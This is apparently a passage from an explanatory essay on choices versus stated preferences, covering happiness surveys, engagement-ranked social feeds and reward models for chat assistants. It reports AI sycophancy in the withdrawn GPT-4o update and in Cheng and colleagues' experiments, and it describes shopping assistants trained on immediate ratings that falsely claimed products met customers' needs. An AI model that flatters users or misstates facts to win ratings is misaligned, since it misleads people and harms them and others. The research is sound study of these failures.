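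They also limit their theory to cases where someone has already judged that feelings are the right standard. That judgment is easy to accept for a minute in cold water, but harder to accept for the choice of a career.

### Choosing against one's own happiness

*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested how far people choose what they expect to make them happiest. The 2,699 respondents were patients in a Denver waiting room, students at Cornell University and a representative sample of American adults. One question compared a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep with one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. In most versions of the survey, people said both which job they would choose and which would give them a happier or more satisfying life.

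The two answers agreed 83% of the time. The exceptions among the students ran mostly in one direction:

| A | B | Expected to be happier with A but chose B | Expected to be happier with B but chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep | Higher pay | 23% | 1% |
| A career following one's interest | A more practical career | 35% | 3% |
| A more fun and social college | A highly selective college | 22% | 3% |
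| An apple | An orange | 3% | 2% |

The percentages leave out students who expected no difference in happiness.

The students also said which option would be better for eleven other things, such as their health, their family's happiness and their social status. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices within each scenario, and the other eleven together explained 21%. Adding the other eleven to happiness raised the share explained only from 38% to 41%. After happiness, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status counted most. Adding the other eleven made more difference in some decisions, such as the choice between the two careers, where it raised the share explained from 24% to 37%.

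Each person gave both answers with the same information, so a wrong forecast of happiness can't explain the gap between the answers. That separates this survey from the experiments on memory, but also means the survey can't detect wrong forecasts. People who expect more money to make them happier may be mistaken even when they choose in line with that expectation.

### Mistakes or other goals

The gap between choice and expected happiness could still be another kind of error, such as acting on impulse or giving too much weight to figures like a salary. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students, only 7% said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret one. The researchers also asked some people which option they would *want* themselves to choose. In 28% of cases this differed from the option they said they would choose, which suggests that weakness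 of will sometimes plays a part. But the other goals still mattered when the researchers used the wanted choice instead of the predicted one.

In all seven scenarios that involved money, people favoured money more when they chose than when they predicted their happiness. Some psychologists, including Christopher Hsee, regard this as a mistake. They think people choose by whatever looks like a solid reason, such as a higher salary, and neglect how they will feel. This resembles Slovic's explanation of why people choose the road programme that saves more lives. The survey can't refute Hsee's view, because a student who has picked the better-paid job may mention purpose or status only to justify the choice.

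The cold-water experiment is stronger evidence of error than the students' career choices. No other goal plausibly explains choosing the longer trial, and people stopped preferring it when they saw the two episodes described together. The students saw both careers described together and still chose against their expected happiness, and hardly any of them retracted the choice. On this evidence, people who repeat a longer pain are mostly making a mistake, whereas people who choose the practical career mostly have other goals, at least by their own account.

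The students' choices were hypothetical, but a later study found that the gap also appears in real ones. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training posts, which last for years, to the national system that assigns them. They also ranked the posts by how they expected to feel in them, and rated features such as prestige. The trade-offs between features implied by their submitted rankings differed substantially from those implied by their expected well-being.

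### Experience as a standard for policy

In *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) consider whether governments could evaluate policies by people's experience. They give two reasons why the forecasts behind people's choices go wrong. People underestimate how far they will adapt to a change, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time, an error called the focusing illusion. For example, a survey question about a wetland makes the respondent think about the wetland, though she may never think about it again. Measuring how people feel in their daily lives could avoid this.

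They suggest the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and report how they felt during each one. It is cheaper than prompting people to report their feelings throughout the day, but it relies on their memory of that one day.

Adaptation is also the basis of critics' main objection. Suppose a man loses the use of his legs, and after a few years his feelings from hour to hour are almost as good as before. Judged by his feelings, preventing such an injury would be worth little beyond the first few years. George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel therefore argued in 2008 that neither choices nor feelings could serve alone as the standard. The man might give up a great deal to walk again, and that need not be an error, because he may want to do things that his mood doesn't depend on. The students' sense of purpose and control over their lives raises the same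 objection.

The objection is weaker for policies on noise, commuting or painful medical procedures, which matter mainly because of how they make people feel. Kahneman and colleagues made a similar point about their own evidence, which came from short episodes in which people were passive.

### Pricing a point of life satisfaction

Governments that use ratings have mostly preferred a broader question, such as "How satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered from 0 to 10. Answering it means judging one's life as a whole, rather than reporting feelings as they occur or recalling one episode.

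| Rating | Typical question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary | How much does it hurt now? | Leaves out goals other than feeling |
| Remembered | How unpleasant was the whole procedure? | Largely ignores how long it lasted |
| Reflective | How satisfied are you with your life? | Depends on what comes to mind and on the standard a person applies |

Reflective ratings, such as life satisfaction, match choices more closely than ratings of happiness do. In the Denver sample, choices went against expected life satisfaction 11% of the time and against expected happiness 17% of the time. Among the medical students, too, the trade-offs implied by life satisfaction were closer to those implied by their choices. This gives economists who trust choices a reason to prefer life satisfaction, but not people who want to know how others feel from hour to hour.

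Under UK Treasury guidance published in 2021, a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for one year is worth £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a programme for lonely people raised the life satisfaction of 1,000 of them by half a point for a year, the benefit would be 500 × £13,000 = £6.5 million. The lower end of the range comes from the value the government already gives to a QALY, and the upper end from estimates of how much income raises life satisfaction. This valuation of life satisfaction therefore rests partly on values the health service gets from choice-based questions.

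Researchers can value a good such as clean air by estimating how much extra income would raise life satisfaction by the same amount. Suppose that clean air raises it by 0.05 points and an extra £1,000 a year raises it by 0.01. Clean air then seems to be worth £5,000 a year. But Benjamin and colleagues point out that people give money more weight when they choose than when they predict their well-being. If the weight of £1,000 in their choices corresponded to 0.015 points, they would pay only about £3,300 a year. Unless other differences between surveys and real choices cancel this out, the method gives higher values than people would pay.

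Which figure is right depends on why people choose money, and the direction of the difference doesn't show that. If they wrongly expect money to make them happy, £5,000 is the better estimate of what clean air does for their well-being. If they choose it to support their parents, £3,300 reflects something that the ratings leave out.

### Whether a 7 means the same to everyone

Comparing ratings between people requires more assumptions than comparing one person's own ratings. One woman's 7 may describe the same feelings as another's 5, and the step from 7 to 8 may be larger than the step from 4 to 5. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in 2019 that unequal steps undermine most research on average happiness. In the earlier example with five-point ratings, rescoring reversed the order of two averages. Bond and Lang showed that if the underlying feelings in both groups follow a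 bell curve but are more spread out in one group, some stretching of the scale always reverses the order.

Suppose one group's happiness ratings average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 2. The first group seems happier, but the second has the higher average if each step up the scale is bigger than the step below it by a constant factor greater than about 1.4. This is because the rescaling gives more weight to very happy people, and the second group has more of them. Bond and Lang found that plausible rescalings could reverse the results in nine prominent areas of happiness research.

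Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald replied in 2022 with evidence about what people do, drawn from surveys that had followed tens of thousands of people in three countries, some for decades. People who gave low ratings to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it later, and the chance of leaving fell along nearly a straight line as the rating rose. If the difference in feeling between neighbouring ratings grew 1.4 times with each step up the scale, the step from 9 to 10 would be about 20 times as big as the step from 0 to 1. The chance of leaving could then follow a straight line only if it depended on feelings in a way that happened to cancel out the growth in the steps.

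The straight-line relationship between ratings and actions is a good reason to doubt extreme rescalings, but it doesn't prove that the steps on the rating scale are equal. It shows how ratings relate to the decision to leave, and that decision may not be proportional to the feeling. Kaiser and Oswald also defend ratings by showing that they predict choices. That gives economists a reason to take ratings seriously, but not to put them above choices when the two conflict.

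Different people seem to use a scale for visible pain in fairly similar ways. In the first colonoscopy study, observers estimated the discomfort of 53 patients who didn't rate it themselves at the time. The average of the observers' estimates for the worst and last moments had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' own later judgments. Life satisfaction is harder to check because other people can't observe it.

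In 2023, Benjamin and a different group of colleagues proposed a way to measure differences in how people use rating scales. They asked people to rate things that are the same for everyone, such as the darkness of a circle, so that differences in the answers reflect scale use. These ratings provide a common basis for comparison, as a reference case would for jurors' awards. The researchers found large differences in scale use, some related to demographics, and correcting for them changed some results about well-being. The correction assumes that someone who avoids the ends of the scale when she rates circles also avoids them when she rates her life.

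The Treasury's method mostly relies on differences between people cancelling out. If people who join a programme use the scale differently from those who don't, the change in their ratings is still informative as long as they keep using the scale the same way. The method goes wrong if the programme itself changes how they use the scale. For example, a man who recovers from depression might raise his life rating only from 6 to 7 because his standards have also risen, and so understate his improvement.

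### Giving reasons

A reflective rating seems preferable to a quick one because people have more chance to notice what they would otherwise miss. The proposed building code for preferences has people think through the trade-offs for the same reason. Timothy Wilson and colleagues tested one kind of reflection in 1993. They offered female students a choice of posters to take home, some of them reproductions of paintings by artists such as Monet and others humorous pictures with captions. Before choosing, half the students wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about something unrelated.

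The students who gave reasons were more likely to take a humorous poster, and when the researchers phoned a few weeks later, these students were less satisfied with their posters than the others. Wilson and colleagues argue that people mention what is easy to put into words. It is easier to say why a caption is funny than why a painting of water lilies is pleasant to live with, so writing reasons shifts attention to the jokes, and the shift wears off once the student takes the poster home.

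The experiment was small and involved a cheap object that people value mainly for its looks. Its standard was later satisfaction, so it would not persuade anyone who thinks the more considered choice is right by definition. But anyone who recommends reflection because it leads to choices people are happier with has to explain this result.

Reflection did help with pain. People who compared two painful episodes in full avoided the longer one, and Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how bad it was on average, so that their memory of its worst moment doesn't determine both answers. Reflection may have helped here because everyone agrees that duration matters and can state it in minutes, so attending to it can only help. The students judging posters had no list of relevant features, and thinking about the ones they could name led them to neglect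 the ones they couldn't. Companies that ask users to reflect on what an app has shown them need to know whether their case is more like the painful episodes or the posters.

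## Social feeds and chat assistants: what users do against what they endorse

Companies that run social feeds rarely ask users to reflect on what they have seen. They record clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, which they call engagement, and rank posts by how likely each user is to engage with them. In April 2023 Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would retweet a tweet or stay on it for two minutes. Companies that run chat assistants collect similar data, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer.

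Clicks meet most of economists' standards for evidence. They are real choices rather than hypothetical ones, each one takes time, and companies can observe far more of them than any laboratory could. But people can also say whether they valued what they saw, either immediately or after living with the consequences, and their answers often conflict with what they did.

### The Twitter audit

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter users valued the tweets that its ranking picked for them. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them, while hiding those tweets from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed, which a feed in date order would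 have shown. They needed this comparison to separate the effect of the ranking from users' own decisions about whom to follow, since a feed could be full of angry tweets only because the user follows angry people.

Participants then read all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also said whether its author was hostile to the opposing side.

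Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and the gap was 0.75 for political tweets. They also left readers with a worse opinion of their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. An earlier version of the paper gives percentages for the political tweets:

| Share of political tweets | Chronological feed | Engagement-ranked feed |
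|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility to the opposing side | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

Participants wanted to see the ranked feed's tweets slightly more than the others overall (0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted to see its political tweets less (0.18). In Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So what people did conflicted with what they said almost only on politics.

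The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the researchers saw each feed only briefly. The feelings people report after one tweet may not last. In a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between supporters of the two parties.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the answers. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, then kept the ten highest. The tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the engagement-ranked feed, and contained less partisan and hostile material.

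Almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People who answered thoughtfully were still glad to see their opponents insulted, so ranking by their answers could give them a more one-sided feed than ranking by their clicks.

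Only twenty tweets were available per person, half of them already selected by engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, the feed contained much less hostility without becoming more one-sided. However, that rule reflects the researchers' view of a good feed, not anything the participants said. Amanda Agan and her colleagues found that ranking Facebook posts by stated preference reduced how much people saw of their own racial or religious group. Perhaps people still endorse political loyalty on reflection, while other kinds of favouritism are more automatic.

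Asking about tweets one at a time may also have contributed to the side effect. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) separated what draws engagement from what an ideal feed would put first, and they judged a feed as a whole, including its balance of perspectives. Someone who wants a balanced feed can still reject each tweet from the other side, because she could do without any particular one. A company that removes every tweet she rejected would then give her a feed she doesn't want.

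In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose which values their whole feed should promote, and the resulting order of posts had no correlation with the engagement ranking. This shows how little engagement reflects the values people name, but not that they would be happier with the feed they configured. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* comes closer to that question. It describes an algorithm that played down extreme users, which reduced divisive content and made people enjoy the platform more.

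People's considered judgments about a feed may depend on the feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of X (formerly Twitter) to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. If those users later approved of their feed's politics, part of that approval could have come from the feed's influence on their opinions.

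### What a reply is a choice between

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X on 19 basic values and collected two feeds from each, one of posts from accounts the person followed and one that the algorithm had chosen. The followed accounts posted things that fitted the person's values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to conflict with them.

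According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the researchers traced the conflict to replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts that offended their values, and the algorithm seemed to weight replies heavily. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the replies caused the change in the feed. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, partly supported this explanation in August 2026, when he said that the system's reply predictions had contributed most to the enraging posts people saw. The company had known that angry replies brought people more of the same, and in the previous month it had boosted the reply prediction 15-fold for posts by friends. He said this had cut enraging posts by an order of magnitude, though the report includes no confirmation of the figure by outside researchers.

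Following an account and replying to a post are both choices. People's deliberate choices about whom to follow agreed with their stated values, but the choices they made while annoyed did not. Ranking feeds by choices therefore requires deciding which choices count.

The company also misreads the reply. A woman who angrily answers a politician's post already on her screen has chosen answering over keeping quiet, but she hasn't chosen a feed with such posts over a feed without them. Revealed-preference theory ranks only options that a person could have picked, so an economist who accepts only choices as evidence could still reject ranking by engagement. He might prefer to observe whether users switch to the chronological feed, which Twitter let them do. But someone who has never touched the setting has chosen passively, and Beshears and colleagues count passive choice among the signs that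 behaviour is a poor guide to a person's interests.

The incentives don't help much here either. Her reply takes up her evening and changes what she sees tomorrow, but she probably considers only the satisfaction of answering back. She can't see the calculation that changes her feed, so its effect gives her no reason to reply only to posts she wants more of.

### A user with two selves

Clicks can also mislead a company that reads them correctly. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has eaten nearly all the chips may want more, or he may hope the host will move the bowl away. A host who goes by how much the guest ate will refill the bowl, which would be fine with salad but may be a mistake with chips.

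Kleinberg and colleagues model a company that wants to make its users happy and judges its success by how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and looks at items one at a time. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The researchers call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

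While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth *v* to it on average. After each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once the reflective self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user stays until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. On average the first phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items and the second lasts *p*/(1 − *p*), so

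expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. Moreishness adds items to the session and subtracts the cost of those items from its value. Suppose that *W* is 1, *v* is 1.3 and *q* is 0.9, and that the company gradually shows more moreish content:

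| Moreishness (*p*) | Average session, in items | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (the pull to keep going) varies, sessions are longest at the point where the user gets no net value from them. As the company increases moreishness, it sees engagement rise until the user suddenly quits.

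The company could also have reached 13 items by finding posts that hold her reflective interest for longer. If *p* stays at 0 and her interest lasts 13 items on average, the session is worth 3.9 to her. The company sees a 13-item session in both cases, so it can't tell from the session data whether the session was worth 3.9 or nothing.

Moreishness isn't always harmful, because content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable too. Suppose that *v* = 1.3 + 0.4*p*. As moreishness increases, the net value rises from 3 to a maximum of 4, when *p* is 0.5 and the session lasts 11 items. It then falls, reaching zero when the session lasts about 16 items. A company that maximised engagement would go well past the best point, but one that removed everything moreish would also make its users worse off.

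The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Infante and colleagues would object that this assumes a rational agent inside the user without showing that there is one. Suppose a man spends an hour laughing at silly videos and afterwards says he should have been reading. He enjoyed the hour, but the model counts that enjoyment only if his reflective self approves of it. Kleinberg and colleagues can point to experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier. That suggests that, at least for some users, the extra time does little for them by the standard of either enjoyment or reflective approval.

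The model also suggests that returning to the app is a better measure of preference than time spent. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a user who keeps coming back must expect to be no worse off for it. Arpit Agarwal and other computer scientists have built a recommender that estimates what people value on reflection from the times at which they return. But the user in the table still opens the app when her sessions are worth nothing to her, so her return shows only that the app is no worse than the alternative. In practice, people may also open an app out of habit, which the model leaves out.

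### The case for engagement data

Companies still have good reasons to rely on engagement. Every user produces it all day at almost no cost, whereas surveys are expensive and reach few people. Engagement data also doesn't depend on how a question is worded or on whether people give the answer that sounds most respectable. Participants in the Twitter audit knew that researchers would read their answers, and none of them had to use the feed those answers produced.

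More data doesn't correct a bias, though. If people reply mostly to what annoys them, a billion replies give a precise measure of what annoys them. Engagement also avoids the biases of surveys but has its own. The cost argument is stronger, and Milli and colleagues accept it. They don't want companies to abandon engagement, which in their audit still carried some information about what people valued.

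One proposal is to use a small number of survey answers to interpret a much larger amount of behavioural data. Suppose a survey finds that people want more of 90% of the posts they like, but only 40% of the posts they reply to. A company could then count likes heavily and replies lightly for everyone, including users it never surveyed. In 2021 Milli and others built a statistical model that learns how to interpret behaviour in this way. Because the approach treats stated preferences as the standard, it carries over any flaws in them, including the taste for insults to the other side.

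### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A feed can only select from posts that people have written, while a company that trains a chat assistant can change its answers until users approve of them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

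OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

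Before releasing the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, and the results looked good. Such tests cover thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

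This is OpenAI's early account of its own mistake. The update combined several changes, and the company doesn't report how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The tests are still informative, because a thumbs-up is a rating, a side-by-side preference is a choice, and usage is behaviour. If all three favoured the update, replacing ratings with choices would not have prevented the error.

### Rating flattery

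Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how much people like flattering answers and how those answers affect them. They first gave 11 leading models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

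The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read either a reply that endorsed their behaviour or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
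|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues covers the first and third experiments. In both, people who got sycophantic replies rated their quality about 9% higher than people who got non-sycophantic replies. They also trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on those ratings would reward the replies that made people less likely to apologise.

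The experiments with imagined conflicts give clearer evidence of a mistake, because participants' judgments can be compared with the forum's verdict. Nobody judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have been right to feel more confident. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. Much of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, so even if someone wanted flattery after careful thought, that preference would not settle whether a company should provide it.

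### Feedback after the consequences

Participants in these experiments rated the advice before acting on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this timing causes much of the problem. Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how following it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. Training on such ratings can therefore reward an assistant for raising people's hopes.

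Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, collects feedback after the outcome. Letting people suffer the effects of bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical, so a language model simulates what the user would do next and what would happen as a result. The evaluator sees this simulation before judging. In the main experiments, the evaluator was also a language model, and it picked the better of two conversations. Both methods therefore used a choice as the signal and differed only in when it was made.

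The researchers trained some shopping assistants on immediate feedback and others with hindsight. The assistants could see the products' features, but the customers could not. In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of those on offer had it. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

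They then tested the assistants on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, questioned an assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep the product. The researchers scored each decision −1 if the person bought a product that failed the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scored 0.8.

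| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two assistants by their first ratings would have found almost no difference. Those ratings correlated significantly with the quality of the decision for the other assistant, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. So a rating can be a fair guide to good advice until a company trains an assistant to raise it. In the experiments on bets and road programmes, by contrast, nobody was adjusting the options to exploit people's errors.

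Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation needn't be accurate, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading the user about them. That removes one reward for deception, but if the simulation wrongly predicts that a certain brand satisfies everyone, training will still reward the assistant for steering people towards that brand.

Shopping also suits the method unusually well. The requirement was fixed in advance, and whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, so hindsight gave people the one piece of information they had lacked. Later judgments can still be wrong when they rely on memory, as with the patients who largely ignored how long a procedure had lasted. Advice about a quarrel is even harder to judge, because a man whose assistant told him not to apologise may never learn how his friend would have responded.

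## Language-model reward models: comparisons against ratings

Besides watching what users do, companies that train chat assistants pay people to judge answers. An annotator either reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, or gives each answer a score. People can't judge every answer an assistant might write, so the company trains a reward model, which predicts the annotators' judgment of any answer as a single number. It then trains the assistant to write answers that get high numbers. If comparisons and ratings rank answers differently, the company's choice between them will affect how the assistant behaves.

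### Fitting scores to comparisons

Most reward models that learn from comparisons use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every answer has a score *r*, and the difference between two scores determines how often people pick one answer over the other:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is three points ahead wins 95%.

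To find the scores, a program starts with rough guesses and checks them against the annotators' picks. For each comparison it computes a penalty, minus the logarithm of the probability, based on the scores, that the annotator would make that pick. If A had a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator picks A and 1.31 when she picks B. The program keeps adjusting the reward model to reduce the total penalty. When 74 of 100 annotators pick A, the best fit puts A ahead by log(74/26), or about 1.05 points. Because the reward model computes its scores from the text, it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

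The formula implies that odds multiply. If people pick A over B two times in three (odds of 2 to 1), and B over C two times in three, they should pick A over C at odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. Real preferences may not fit this. Suppose people pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the program finds the closest match. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that each pair counts towards this match in proportion to how often it appears in the data. If annotators hardly ever see A next to C, the fitted order is A, B, C. If they hardly ever see A next to B, it is B, C, A. The order therefore depends on which pairs the company shows, even when the annotators' preferences stay the same.

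### Fitting scores to ratings

Fitting a reward model to ratings is ordinary regression. The model predicts the rating, and the penalty is the squared error, so predicting 2.5 for an answer rated 3 gives a penalty of 0.25. If one annotator rates an answer 3 and another rates it 4, the best prediction is 3.5. This method assumes that the steps on the scale are equal and that all annotators use the scale in the same way.

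A reward model trained on ratings gives scores that can be interpreted on their own. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia trained both kinds of reward model for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their regression model's scores mostly stayed between 0, for an unhelpful answer, and 4, for a perfectly helpful one. Their best comparison model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard test, and those numbers make sense only next to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Its scores can identify the best of ten answers without showing whether that answer is any good. Likewise, an annotator's choice between two useless answers doesn't show that she wants either of them.

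### Why comparisons became the default

Anthropic and OpenAI both trained assistants on comparisons in 2022, and Wang and colleagues call this the traditional approach. One reason to use comparisons is that they are often easier to make than ratings. Many people could say which of two poems about roses in Shakespeare's style they like more, though few could say whether one deserves a 5 or a 6.

Comparisons also avoid a problem that made jurors' awards erratic, which is that people use the same scale differently. A strict annotator may rate two answers 3 and 4, while a generous one rates them 6 and 7. If each of them picks the better answer instead, the difference in strictness has no effect. Ratings also tend to bunch at the top of the scale, where a company most needs to tell good answers from slightly better ones.

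Comparisons also have a drawback, since the annotator has to read two texts and keep both in mind. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) write in *The Benefits of Diversity* that ratings are far more plentiful and still the usual form of feedback in most other applications. They add that most published findings favour comparisons, and that they know of only one paper arguing the opposite.

These reasons for using comparisons differ from the economist's reason for trusting choice, which is that people bear the consequences of what they choose. An annotator doesn't have to live with the answer she picks, and her hourly pay is the same whichever one she picks. The case for comparisons therefore has to rest on how reliable they are and how well they predict what users want.

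### How often the two methods disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was among the first papers to test whether ratings and comparisons rank answers the same way. The researchers recruited 26 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge answers from Alpaca-7B, a small and long outdated language model. Thirteen people rated 1,000 answers one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. The other 13 compared the same answers in 500 pairs and could call a pair equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments of each answer or pair, and counted the higher-rated answer as the winner of its pair.

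| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first answer better | Comparison: second answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first answer higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second answer higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The methods gave the same result for 40.6% of the pairs, so they disagreed about 59% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that judged 42,000 pairs in both ways. The paper's tables show these two figures the other way round.)

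Most of the nearly 60% disagreement between the two methods comes from ties rather than preference reversals. In 45% of the pairs, one method produced a winner and the other produced a tie. Ties are common with ratings because many answers get the same number, and these raters gave a large share of the answers a perfect 7. Both methods produced a winner in 41.5% of the pairs. The winners differed in 14.2% of all pairs, or about 34% of those where both methods produced a winner.

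The agreement is also weak, however. The two sets of labels matched 40.6% of the time, only a little more than the roughly 33% expected by chance, given how often each method produced each result.

Much of this disagreement could be noise, because annotators disagree even when they answer the same question. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth person's comparisons against the majority of the other three and found 62.7% agreement, using a more lenient scoring that gives half a point when only one of the two labels is a tie. Under the same scoring, the ratings and comparisons in the table above agree 63.1% of the time. Changing the method therefore changed the label about as often as going from three annotators' majority to a fourth annotator. The method probably has some effect of its own, since three people's combined judgment should be less noisy than one person's. The pairs on which the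 methods disagreed were closer in quality, as one would expect if noise decided many of them.

The ratings and comparisons also came from different people, so the experiment can't show that anyone contradicted herself, as the students with the two bets did. With the road safety programmes, the gap always favoured the programme that saved more lives. Here the order of the two answers was arbitrary, so the table can't show whether the gap consistently favours one kind of answer. The evidence that it does comes from annotators' explanations of a few pairs. In one pair, the people who compared the answers preferred the denser text and found the other dull, while the people who rated them marked the dense text down. The paper's abstract describes a case that went the other way.

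GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both ratings and comparisons, and the two agreed 42% of the time, barely above the 38% expected by chance. Since the same model gave both, a difference between judges can't explain the disagreement. GPT-4's ratings and comparisons agreed half the time. These results show that the wording of the request matters a good deal when a company uses a language model as its annotator, but they show much less about people.

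Bansal and colleagues also had people rate each of two answers shown together. These ratings disagreed with the one-at-a-time ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. The researchers attribute this to people noticing different qualities when they see answers side by side, but without a second round of one-at-a-time ratings from new people, we can't tell how much of the 58% is noise.

### Tests that favour their own kind of data

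Bansal and colleagues then asked which method trains a better assistant. They fitted one reward model to GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another to its comparisons. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. People judged the selected answer against one from an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two or by rating each.

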